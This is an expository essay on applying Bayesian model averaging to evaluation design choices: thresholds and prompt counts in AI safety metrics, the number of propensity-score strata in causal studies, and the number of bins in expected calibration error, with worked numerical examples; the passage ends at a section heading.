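# Bayesian Model Averaging over Evaluation Design Choices in AI Safety Metrics

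## Evaluation choices and Bayesian model averaging

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system, such as a language model or an agent built on one, behaves in situations where misbehaviour would matter. Evaluators might check whether the system helps with dangerous requests, or whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They usually reduce thousands of raw replies to a single number, making choices along the way that other competent analysts could have made differently.

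Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for cases where several models could describe the same data and nobody knows which is right. It weights each model by its probability given the data and averages their answers. A model here is a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities to possible data, not the language model under test. Economists and ecologists use the method, and researchers in causal inference have applied it to the number of strata, which are groups of subjects with a similar estimated chance of receiving a treatment. Whether it also suits evaluation choices depends on how each choice affects the reported number and on what the averaging formula assumes.

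### One test, 36 specifications

Evaluators might test an AI system by sending it harmful requests. After each reply, the system states how confident it is that the reply was safe. A second AI system judges each reply, scoring its harmfulness from 0 to 1. The evaluators want to measure the failure rate, which is the share of replies that count as harmful, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between the first system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

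Both numbers depend on the analysts' choices as well as on the replies. The analysts have to pick the judge's score above which a reply counts as harmful, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are all defensible. They also have to decide whether to send 100, 300 or 1,000 prompts. For the calibration error, they sort the replies into bins by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and they could use 5, 10, 15 or 20 bins. A specification is one complete set of such choices, for example a threshold of 0.5, 300 prompts and 10 bins. The calibration error has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 specifications, and the failure rate has nine because the bins do not affect it.

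Real evaluations leave many more choices open. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats a benchmark score as an observation that depends not only on the AI system but also on the benchmark's version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) lists 29 open choices for a single study of six AI systems. Varying only nine of them produced 384 specifications.

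Evaluation choices can also change the result substantially. When Gringras gave AI systems the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole measurement procedure and is not evidence that the systems became safer or less safe. Changing the scoring alone, by using a keyword-based refusal detector instead of an AI judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

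Readers of evaluations seldom see any of this. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reported results and found that 21 gave a point estimate with no measure of variability. Ordinary error bars would have helped only partly, because they describe sampling noise within one specification, not variation across specifications.

### What the number is meant to estimate

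The estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. It is easy to leave unstated because the same calculation can estimate different quantities. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, gives an example. The share of benchmark questions that an AI system answered correctly can estimate benchmark accuracy, which is its performance on exactly those questions, or generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are themselves a sample from that population. Two AI systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

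The failure rate in the imagined test has the same ambiguity. It could describe these 300 prompts or all the harmful requests that users might send. According to *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper about measuring mentions in AI-generated answers, using a different sample of prompts changes the estimate, and possibly its bias, but not the estimand, provided the evaluators defined the population in advance. If the list of prompts and their weights defines the population, reweighting the list changes the estimand. An ordering of AI systems under one estimand should therefore not be read as their ordering under another (*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, 2026).

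### Uncertainty and selection

Honest evaluators are uncertain about the specification when, for example, they do not know whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the better threshold and would be just as unsure if they had never looked at a result.

Suppose the evaluators run all nine specifications of the failure rate and publish the lowest result. This selection biases the reported rate downward even when every specification is sound. If the true rate were 14% under all nine, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate would be about 11% on average. The bias is smaller when specifications reuse the same replies, because they share much of their error. But when the true rate differs between specifications, the evaluators can also lower the reported rate by choosing a specification with a lower true rate.

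*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers can select results without consciously fishing for them, by tuning reasonable-seeming choices, many of them implicit, until a pattern appears. Selection also takes less effort now. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that a user can tell AI agents to search a large space of specifications and get back a coherent rationale for whichever one is selected. The selected analysis will look valid in isolation.

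The direct remedy is to commit to a specification before seeing results, a practice that Gringras calls virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Disclosure is a weaker remedy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes reporting questions on optional stopping (ending data collection once the result looks right), flexible analytic choices, and which analysis plans the evaluators fixed beforehand.

Averaging responds to uncertainty, but it limits selection only if the evaluators set the list of specifications and their prior weights before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose a list to get the result they want as easily as they can choose a single specification.

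### The averaging formula

The standard tutorial is by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*. Their complaint is that data analysts typically select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident. The alternative is:

p(Δ | D) = Σ p(Δ | M, D) p(M | D)

Here Δ is the quantity of interest, D is the data, and the sum runs over the candidate models M. The term p(Δ | M, D) is what an analyst would conclude about Δ using model M alone. The term p(M | D) is the model's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data, and it serves as the model's weight. The left side is a conclusion about Δ that does not depend on any single model.

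*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with the example of a late train. The most likely cause of the delay is a slow freight train ahead, with probability 0.60; a hailstorm has probability 0.25 and a serious accident 0.15. A passenger who plans on the freight train alone has a 40% chance of planning on the wrong cause. The passenger cares about the length of the delay rather than its cause, so the sensible forecast weights the delay expected under each cause by that cause's probability.

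Bayes's rule supplies the weights:

p(M | D) = p(D | M) p(M) / Σ p(D | M′) p(M′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate models, so the weights add up to one. The prior p(M) is the probability that the analyst gave the model before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood p(D | M) is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the model's prior for its parameters θ.

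p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

If an AI system fails on 14 of 100 prompts, a model that treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in advance has a marginal likelihood of 1/101, or about 0.010. A second model, which treats every rate from 0% to 30% as equally likely and excludes higher rates, has a marginal likelihood of about 0.033. Both models include the best-fitting rate of 14% and give nearly the same estimate. But if the models have equal prior probabilities, the second gets more than three times the weight, because the first puts 70% of its prior on rates that make 14 failures in 100 almost impossible.

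The formula is meant to behave this way, but as a result the width of a prior, which hardly affects the estimate within a model, can decide which model dominates the average. Hoeting and colleagues advise a prior wide enough to be fairly flat wherever the data are informative, and not much wider. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, recounts that, at the extreme, very diffuse priors cause the simplest model to be preferred regardless of the data. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, stresses that the weights remain sensitive to prior assumptions however large the sample grows.

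A model's weight is formally the probability that the model is true, given the priors and assuming that one of the candidates is true. That assumption is rarely believable. Mattei prefers to read the weight as the probability that the model is the most useful candidate, and adds that a weight close to one may only show that the model is less useless than the others.

The tutorial's medical example illustrates how much a single model can leave out. It used data from a clinical trial of 312 patients with a liver disease to predict survival. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most probable model held only 17% of the posterior probability, and a model that earlier researchers had selected held 5%. Among patients whom the averaged model placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for a standard selection method and 72%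 for the single most probable model. The statistician David Draper, commenting on the tutorial, estimated standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points for these figures and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". The claim that averaging represents uncertainty more honestly is better supported.

### Variance within and between specifications

That statement comes from the variance of the averaged answer. Write w for a model's weight, Δ̂ for its estimate and Δ̄ for the weighted average of the estimates. The variance formula that Sroka and colleagues give then rearranges into two parts:

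Var(Δ | D) = Σ w Var(Δ | M, D) + Σ w (Δ̂ − Δ̄)²

The first sum is the within-specification variance, the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew which specification to use. The second is the between-specification variance, which comes from differences between the specifications' estimates.

We assume for now that three specifications of the imagined test each come with a statistical model of the same replies, and that all three estimate the same failure rate.

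| Specification | Failure rate | Standard error (points) | Weight | Distance from average (points) | Weight × distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | −3.2 | 5.12 |
| B | 14% | 2 | 0.3 | +0.8 | 0.19 |
| C | 20% | 2 | 0.2 | +6.8 | 9.25 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.2%. Each specification has a variance of 2² = 4, so the within-specification variance is 4. The last column adds up to a between-specification variance of 14.56. The total variance is 18.56, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. An evaluator who reported only specification A would have published 10% with a standard error of 2 points, less than half the uncertainty in the averaged result.

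Nearly four-fifths of the variance here comes from disagreement between specifications. Running four times as many prompts would halve each standard error, but if the weights and estimates stayed the same, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 4.3 to 3.9. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) likewise explains that when differences between models account for most of the variance, the choice of model matters more than the variability within any one model. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) develops a method for dividing the variance further and attributing a share to each choice when several are open at once.

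The weights are as open to question as the estimates, because they depend on the priors. If the three specifications started with equal priors, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 imply marginal likelihoods in the ratio 5:3:2. If the evaluators had given C a prior of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the same data would have produced weights of about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43, and an average of 15.1%. The original average of 13.2% also doesn't match the estimate from any of the three specifications. Hinne and colleagues point out that an average can be a value that no candidate model supports, which they attribute to reducing a distribution with several peaks to a single point. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the three rates and their weights next to the average.

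### One dataset, one Δ

The formula uses the same data D and the same quantity Δ for every model. The weights depend on a shared D because marginal likelihoods are comparable only when they are probabilities of the same observations. For the average to make sense, Δ must also mean the same thing in each model. Steel requires a quantity with "a common interpretation across models", and Mattei requires one with "the same meaning in all models". Neither mentions nesting, where one model is a special case of another, as part of this requirement.

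Quantities with the same name can have different meanings in different models. Banner and Higgs (2017) warn that a regression coefficient's interpretation can change when other variables enter the model, so averaging it across models may not be meaningful. But wide disagreement between estimates does not prove that their meaning differs. Steel describes a study of capital punishment in which 20 models gave estimates from 63.6 net lives lost per execution to 20.9 saved. These models disagreed about the same quantity, which is the situation averaging is for.

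Rates of 10%, 14% and 20% with those weights average to 13.2% whether they are estimates of one failure rate or of three different ones. An analyst has to decide which is the case separately for bins, for thresholds and for prompts, before computing any weights.

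## The number of strata in a causal study

Causal researchers face a choice much like the number of bins. When they cannot run a randomised trial to estimate a treatment's effect, they often sort the subjects into strata and compare treated with untreated subjects within each one. The number of strata, K, affects the estimate and has customarily been five since the 1980s. Statisticians have developed Bayesian methods that carry uncertainty about such choices into the final estimate. Two of these methods differ in whether they let the outcomes influence the weights.

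### Confounding and the propensity score

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance. In an observational study, treatment depends on doctors, patients or circumstances, so the treated may differ from the untreated before treatment begins. *Causal Inference Under Mis-Specification* (Stephens, Nobre and colleagues, 2023) defines confounding as the dependence of treatment on characteristics that also influence the outcome.

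Suppose 800 patients have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases. The outcome is a recovery score out of 100.

| Patients | Treated | Untreated | Mean score, treated | Mean score, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 300 | 75 | 70 |
| Severe | 300 | 100 | 45 | 40 |

The drug adds 5 points in both groups. But the treated patients average 52.5 and the untreated 62.5, so the drug appears to lower scores by 10 points in a plain comparison.

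Comparing like with like is easy when patients differ in one characteristic but impossible when they differ in forty, because hardly any two patients match on all of them. The propensity score reduces the forty characteristics to one number, the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives the treatment. In the example, it is 0.25 for mild cases and 0.75 for severe ones. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves, following Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin (1983), that comparing patients with equal scores removes all confounding from the measured characteristics. Confounding from unmeasured characteristics remains, whatever number of strata K the researcher picks.

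Researchers seldom know the true scores. They usually estimate them with a logistic regression of treatment on the characteristics, and almost every subject ends up with a slightly different score. To compare subjects anyway, they sort everyone by score, cut the list into K strata of equal size, and average the differences between treated and untreated subjects:

τ̂(K) = Σ (n_k / n) (Ȳ_1k − Ȳ_0k)

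Here n_k is the number of subjects in stratum k, n is the total, and Ȳ_1k and Ȳ_0k are the mean outcomes of the treated and untreated subjects in that stratum. The estimand is the average treatment effect, τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a subject's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the same subject's outcome without it.

### Five strata, more, or fewer

Subjects in the same stratum have similar but not equal scores. The treated subjects still tend to have somewhat higher scores than the untreated ones, so some confounding remains within each stratum. Narrower strata reduce this confounding, but they contain fewer subjects, and a stratum with only treated or only untreated subjects allows no comparison.

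A constructed example shows the size of both effects. The scores of 800 subjects are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The outcome without treatment rises by half a point for every 0.01 of score, and the treatment adds the same amount to every subject's outcome.

| K | Remaining bias (points) | Subjects per stratum | Expected treated subjects in the lowest stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 800 | 400 |
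| 2 | 3.2 | 400 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 160 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 80 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 40 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 20 | 2 |

Five strata remove about 95% of the bias here. Rosenbaum and Rubin recommended five based on a similar calculation by William Cochran, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* also states that five strata remove much of the bias in many settings. With 40 strata, the bias is negligible, but the lowest stratum has roughly a one in ten chance of containing no treated subject.

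Whether a bias of 0.56 points matters depends on the sample size. If outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points among subjects with the same score, the standard error at K = 5 is about 0.83. The bias is two-thirds of a standard error, and a 95% interval contains the true effect about 90% of the time. With 80,000 subjects, the standard error falls to 0.083 but the bias stays at 0.56. The bias is now nearly seven standard errors, so the interval almost never contains the true effect. This is why Stephens and colleagues note that stratification gives consistent estimates only if the number of strata grows with the sample.

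Using more strata can reduce the noise in a causal estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* estimates the effect of a school meal programme on children's body mass index with the number of strata, K, set to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80. The standard error fell as K rose from 5 to 50, but could not be calculated at 80 because some strata had only one treated or one untreated child. Finer strata can reduce noise by removing outcome differences between the subjects being compared. The choice of K hardly affected the conclusion in this dataset. The stratified estimates were all slightly negative, statistically insignificant and close to one another, whereas the raw difference was 0.534.

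One rule sets the number of strata, K, to the largest value that leaves at least one treated and one untreated subject in every stratum. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016) proposes this rule and emphasises that it uses no outcome data. The rule suits large samples because K grows with sample size, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes its theory as incomplete. It still returns a single K, and the researcher then reports a standard error as if that K had been the only candidate.

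### Averaging over designs without looking at outcomes

Liao and Zigler (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Design Stage of Two-Stage Bayesian Propensity Score Analysis*, divide a study into two stages. In the design stage the researcher estimates the scores and uses them to form strata, matched pairs or weights. In the analysis stage the researcher compares outcomes. Most researchers treat the finished design as fixed once the second stage begins, even though slightly different scores would have put some subjects into other strata. Liao and Zigler average over the possible designs instead:

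f(Δ | T, X, Y) = ∫ f(Δ | T, X, Y, ν) f(ν | T, X) dν

Δ is the treatment effect, T records who received the treatment, X holds the subjects' characteristics and Y their outcomes. ν is one complete design, such as an assignment of every subject to a stratum. The first factor under the integral is the conclusion about the effect given that design, and the second is the design's probability.

In practice, the researcher approximates the integral by repeated sampling. Each time, they draw a plausible set of coefficients for the propensity score model, calculate everyone's score, build the design, and draw effects from the analysis under that design. The pooled draws describe the effect with uncertainty about the design included.

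The integral resembles the formula for Bayesian model averaging, except that f(ν | T, X) deliberately omits Y, so a design gets no extra weight for agreeing with the outcomes. Liao and Zigler concede that the result may therefore not count as a standard Bayesian posterior. They compare it to multiple imputation, which fills in missing data several times, and judge it by how well its intervals perform in simulations.

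There are two reasons for keeping outcomes out of the design. First, as in a randomised trial, fixing the design before anyone has outcomes prevents researchers from choosing it for the result it gives. Second, even when researchers are honest, fitting a single Bayesian model to both treatment and outcome lets the outcomes influence the estimated propensity scores. A set of scores can then gain probability because it helps to predict outcomes, even if it poorly describes who got treated. Orihara, Momozaki and Sugasawa (2025), in *Bayesian Doubly Robust Causal Inference via Posterior Coupling*, warn that this feedback may spoil the scores' ability to balance the groups. Stephens and colleagues report that the estimated effect does not converge to the true value under such a joint model. The usual remedy, called cutting feedback, is to estimate the scores from T and X alone.

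Liao and Zigler summarise the role of the design in one ratio:

share due to design = B² / (B² + σ²)

B² is the variance of the estimated effect between designs, and σ² is the average variance within a design, as in the variance split for specifications.

Liao and Zigler simulated 200 datasets of 1,000 subjects, with a true effect of 1.5, to see which methods are sensitive. Of each subject's 20 characteristics, five were confounders, five affected only the treatment, five affected only the outcome, and five affected neither. They applied six methods with four versions of the propensity score model, drawing 1,000 sets of scores each time. The table covers the smallest and largest versions.

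| Method | Design share, confounders only | Design share, all 20 characteristics | Coverage of 95% intervals, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 25% | 67% | 88.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 35% | 57% | 96.2% |
| Caliper matching, one match | 24% | 42% | 94.8% |
| Caliper matching, five matches | 8% | 34% | 93.8% |
| Stratification, K = 5 | 4% | 29% | 98.4% |
| Doubly robust estimation | 1% | 7% | 100% |

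Coverage is the percentage of intervals that contain the true effect. Inverse probability weighting was the most sensitive method with all 20 characteristics. It divides each treated subject's outcome by the propensity score, so a subject whose score moves from 0.02 to 0.01 counts twice as much as before. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each treated subject with the untreated subject whose score is closest, and a small change in the scores can change the match. Caliper matching picks at random among untreated subjects within a set distance, and using five matches instead of one reduces the effect of chance. Stratification is much steadier, since most subjects stay in the same stratum when their scores shift a little. Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a model of the outcome and depends least on the scores. The outcome model was correct in this simulation, which makes the method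 look better than it would with an incorrect model.

Averaging over designs did not always reduce error. With all 20 characteristics, it reduced the mean squared error of nearest-neighbour matching to 0.042, from 0.074 in an analysis using one set of scores. For inverse probability weighting, the error rose from 0.069 to 0.086, probably because some of the averaged designs contained extreme weights. Liao and Zigler do not claim that either approach is generally better. One later application, *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors*, used their ideas and found the design uncertainty negligible in its own data.

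The stratification results also show that the design share can be small when the estimates are biased. With confounders only, the share was 4%, but the 95% intervals covered the true effect only 90.2% of the time. The estimates were too high by 0.078 on average, and Liao and Zigler suspect that five strata were too few. Every design in the average used K = 5, so B² did not include any uncertainty about the number of strata.

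Liao and Zigler fix four things before averaging: the estimand, the form of the propensity score model, the type of method, and the way of estimating the effect. Their study of coal-fired power plants shows why fixing the estimand matters. It compares fine-particle pollution in 22,723 American zip code areas with high or low exposure to power plant emissions. The estimated effect of high exposure was 1.75 with stratification, 1.59 with caliper matching and 1.95 with doubly robust estimation. Matching estimates the effect in the exposed areas, whereas stratification estimates the average effect over all areas, so the two could differ even with perfect data, and an average of 1.75 and 1.59 would describe neither population.

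Stratification and doubly robust estimation both aim at the average over all areas, so a difference in target does not explain the gap between them. The doubly robust interval, from 1.86 to 2.05, does not overlap with any of the others. The design shares for these two methods were only 13% and 11%, because each share measures variation within one type of method. Neither share includes the gap between the two methods, which is the largest disagreement in the study. A researcher could legitimately average over that gap, but would have to put both methods on the list first.

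### Averaging over K with the outcomes

Liao and Zigler held the number of strata, K, fixed. In *Bayesian-based Propensity Score Subclassification Estimator*, Orihara and Momozaki (2024) instead treat K as unknown and average the effect over its values. They object that researchers set K at five out of tradition, usually without consulting the data.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the outcomes. Stratification has none, and part of its appeal is that researchers don't have to say how outcomes are distributed. Orihara and Momozaki therefore use general Bayesian updating, which replaces the likelihood with a loss, a measure of how badly a parameter value θ fits the data:

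π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) exp{−ω L(θ)}

Here π(θ) is the prior, L(θ) is the total loss and ω is the learning rate, which determines how strongly the data move the prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes's rule. With any other loss, the data do not automatically determine ω.

The learning rate ω controls the width of the interval. Suppose θ is the mean of 800 outcomes, the loss is the sum of squared distances from θ, and the prior is flat. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(2ωn). A learning rate of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.035, and a rate of 0.125 doubles it to 0.071. The estimate is the same in both cases. The interval is therefore a reliable measure of uncertainty only if ω was chosen well.

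To average over K, Orihara and Momozaki use a reversible-jump sampler, an algorithm that moves between statistical models as well as between parameter values. At each step the sampler has a current K and a current draw of the parameters. It proposes another K with a new draw, computes an acceptance ratio, and moves if the ratio is at least 1. If the ratio is smaller, it moves with that probability and otherwise stays. The fraction of steps it spends at each K becomes the weight p(K | D), and the final answer is

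p(τ | D) = Σ p(τ | K, D) p(K | D)

with the sum running up to a maximum K that the analyst sets. In form, this is Bayesian model averaging.

In simulations with 800 subjects and known propensity scores, averaging over the number of strata, K, gave intervals with coverage closest to the intended 95%. Coverage was 80.7% for the ordinary frequentist estimator with K = 5, 91.1% when one K was selected from the data, and 96.7% with averaging. Bias could explain the low coverage with five strata. If the intervals had the right width for the sampling noise, a bias of about 1.1 standard errors would reduce coverage to that level.

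But researchers almost never know the true scores. When Orihara and Momozaki estimated the scores from the data, selection had an error of 1.48 and averaging had an error of 2.91, and both produced intervals that were too wide. Part of the excess width may come from standard errors that ignore the estimation of the scores. Such standard errors are often too large because, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, the effect estimate tends to vary less with estimated scores than with true ones. That does not explain why averaging had nearly twice the error of selection. On this evidence, averaging over K improves the intervals in an idealised setting, but researchers with real data have no reason yet to prefer it to selecting a good K.

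### What the weights on K depend on

In ordinary model averaging a model's weight depends on its marginal likelihood. The weights on K look like the same thing, but the acceptance ratio that Orihara and Momozaki print leads somewhere else. Write the loss-based posterior for a given K in full:

π_K(θ | D) = π(θ) exp{−ω L_K(θ)} / Z_K

Z_K is the normalising constant, the number that makes the posterior integrate to one. It equals the prior average of exp{−ω L_K(θ)}, so it is large when parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand fit well. It is the nearest counterpart of a marginal likelihood that a loss-based method has. The printed ratio for a jump from K to K′ is

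r = π_K′(θ′ | D) / π_K(θ | D)

where θ and θ′ are draws from the respective posteriors. Two things are unusual about it. The densities already include division by Z_K and Z_K′, and the ratio has no term for the density from which the sampler drew θ′. A standard sampler would use the densities before normalisation and then correct for the way it generated the draws. With draws from the posteriors and equal priors on K, everything in that corrected ratio cancels except Z_K′ / Z_K, and the time spent at each K is proportional to Z_K. In the printed ratio the constants have been divided out before the comparison starts.

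This leaves the height of each posterior at a draw from itself. For a normal posterior with standard deviation s, that height is exp(−z²/2) / (s√(2π)), where z is the draw's distance from the centre in standard deviations. The distribution of z is the same for every K, so only s makes a systematic difference. If the sampler keeps its current draw until it accepts a jump, the long-run weight on each K is proportional to 1/s. If it redraws at every step, it still favours small s, but less strongly.

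Suppose the posterior for the effect has a standard deviation of 1.0 at K = 5 and 0.8 at K = 10, and that Z is 20 times larger at K = 10. Weights proportional to Z would be about 5% and 95%. Weights from the printed ratio would be 44% and 56%, and would be the same if Z were 20 times larger at K = 5 instead. The printed ratio gives the most weight to the K with the narrowest posterior, regardless of how well that K fits the data or how biased it is. Software that includes the missing terms would give different weights. If the learning rate is also tuned separately for each K, the tuning changes s and therefore the weights.

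Repairing the ratio would not turn the weights into marginal likelihoods. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that the normalising constant Z of a loss-based posterior depends on conventions that do not affect the posterior. For example, adding a quantity that does not involve θ to the loss changes Z but leaves every estimate and interval the same. With a learning rate of 1, adding 3 to the loss at K = 10 multiplies Z by e⁻³, or about 1/20, which would cancel the twentyfold advantage in the example. If that advantage came from a difference in loss, doubling the learning rate ω would roughly square it, to 400.

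*General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) describes a related obstacle. The exponential of a negative loss may not have a finite integral over the possible data. If it doesn't, it defines no probability distribution, and the usual tools for comparing models do not apply. Squared loss does not have this problem, since exp{−ω(y − θ)²} is proportional to a normal density with variance 1/(2ω). An analyst could treat that density as a model of the outcomes and compute a true marginal likelihood from it, but this would bring back the assumption about outcomes that the analyst used the loss to avoid.

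Later work has not settled the matter. In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Orihara and colleagues extend their newer method to stratification. They say the reversible-jump algorithm can be applied there too and refer readers to the 2024 version for details.

### Outcomes and the largest K

Under Liao and Zigler's rule, K is part of the design, and its probability may depend only on T and X. Orihara and Momozaki break this rule because their weights come from a loss that involves the outcomes, however the ratio is computed.

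There is some justification for using the outcomes to choose K, the number of strata. The bias left by too few strata depends on how steeply the outcome changes with the propensity score. If the outcome did not change with the score, one stratum would be enough, but data on treatments and characteristics alone could not reveal this. A method that ignores outcomes therefore has to guard against confounding that may not exist. Using the outcomes to choose K also does not in itself let them alter the propensity scores, where the harm from feedback is best documented. And a researcher who fixes the algorithm in advance cannot try different values of K until one gives a welcome result.

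Still, when the weights depend on the outcomes, a researcher can't finish the design and show it to critics before opening the outcome data, as they could with outcome-free weights. That loss would be easier to accept if the weights used the outcomes to detect residual bias, but weights based on how narrow the posterior is don't do that.

The analyst must still choose the maximum K. Orihara and Momozaki use 10, 25 and 40. A maximum is a strong prior, since it gives every larger K a probability of zero. If all values from 1 to 40 start out equally likely, the values up to 10 share a quarter of the prior probability, whereas with a maximum of 10 they have all of it. A researcher who tries several maxima and reports the most convenient one is still selecting a result, but through the maximum instead of K itself. The analyst can set the maximum without looking at outcomes by using the number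 of treated and untreated subjects in the thinnest stratum.

A researcher can also compute an outcome-free average over K by giving each K a prior weight, running Liao and Zigler's procedure for each one, and combining the results with the weights unchanged. This can't identify the best K, but it shows how much not knowing K adds to the uncertainty of the estimate.

### The same treatment effect for every K

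None of these objections concerns the meaning of the average. The estimand, τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is defined without reference to strata, so it is the same quantity whether or not the subjects are divided into groups. The subjects and outcomes are also the same for every K.

With unlimited data, the estimates for K = 5 and K = 10 in the constructed case would settle 0.56 and 0.14 points above the true effect. Researchers recognise these distances as errors because they know both estimates are meant to measure the true effect. Someone might object that the two limits are different estimands, but no doctor wants to know the five-stratum effect of a drug for its own sake. When estimates differ because they miss the same target by different amounts, their spread is evidence about the size of the errors and belongs in the reported uncertainty.

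The benefit of averaging becomes visible with 80,000 subjects. The interval for K = 5 missed the true effect by nearly seven standard errors. An average with equal weights on 5, 10 and 20 strata would be about 0.25 points too high, but its 95% interval would contain the true effect, because differences between the three estimates contribute a standard deviation of about 0.23 and raise the total standard deviation from 0.08 to about 0.24. K = 20 alone would be more accurate, off by only 0.04 points. Averaging cannot cancel the three biases because they all point in the same direction, but it does protect a researcher who does not know that 20 is the better choice.

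The estimates for different K can lose their common target if analysts handle thin strata carelessly. Some analysts drop any stratum that has no untreated subjects. The estimate then describes only the remaining subjects, and a different K may remove different people. Averaging over K remains coherent only if every K on the list keeps the whole population, or if the analyst removes the same subjects for every K before forming any strata.

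## The number of bins in a calibration error

Bins group answers with similar stated confidence, as strata group units with similar propensity scores. To check whether an AI system is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, an evaluator needs many answers at that confidence. There are seldom enough at exactly 80%, so the evaluator pools them into a bin with answers at similar confidence. The number of bins affects the result, as the number of strata did.

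### What the error measures

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For n answers in B bins, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence.

Developers use these confidences to decide when a system should decline to answer, when it should try to correct itself, and how far users should trust it (Dai and Wang, 2026, *Beyond 0–100*). Safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a request or reply is harmful, need calibration for similar reasons. Suppose a developer sends every item with a score between 0.4 and 0.8 to human reviewers. If only 20% of the items scored at 0.7 are harmful, the reviewers will spend much of their time on harmless ones, and the scores will overstate the number of harmful items.

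The binned error is an estimate of something that nobody can observe directly, a distinction that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) draws for AI forecasts. If c is the stated confidence, the true calibration error is

E |P(correct | c) − c|

This definition contains no bins. The evaluator adds them only to estimate P(correct | c), which is unknown, from a limited number of answers.

Researchers usually trace ECE to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), as *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) does. The 2015 paper does define ECE, but the same three researchers had already defined it, with ten bins of equal width, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). Both papers used ECE only to test new methods. The 2015 method itself averages over the number of bins.

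### Cancellation and noise

Suppose an AI system gives forty answers, which fall into four groups of ten.

| Group | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | +0.05 |

With four bins, the calibration error is the average size of the four gaps, 0.125. With two bins, groups 1 and 2 together have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60, so their gaps cancel. Groups 3 and 4 together have a gap of 0.10, so the error is 0.05. With a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.725 and the accuracy is 0.675, so the error is also 0.05.

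Groups 1 and 2 look perfectly calibrated when they share a bin only because overconfidence in one offsets underconfidence in the other. Splitting a bin never lowers the computed error, and raises it only when the parts have gaps of opposite sign. So going from one bin to two left the error unchanged here, while going from two to four more than doubled it.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 ImageNet images. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

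More bins also add noise. Even a perfectly calibrated system would show a gap in each group of ten by chance, and taking absolute values stops those gaps from cancelling. On the forty answers, its average error would be about 0.11 with four bins, 0.07 with two and 0.05 with one. The observed errors of 0.125, 0.05 and 0.05 are therefore no evidence that the system is miscalibrated.

### How much the bin count matters in practice

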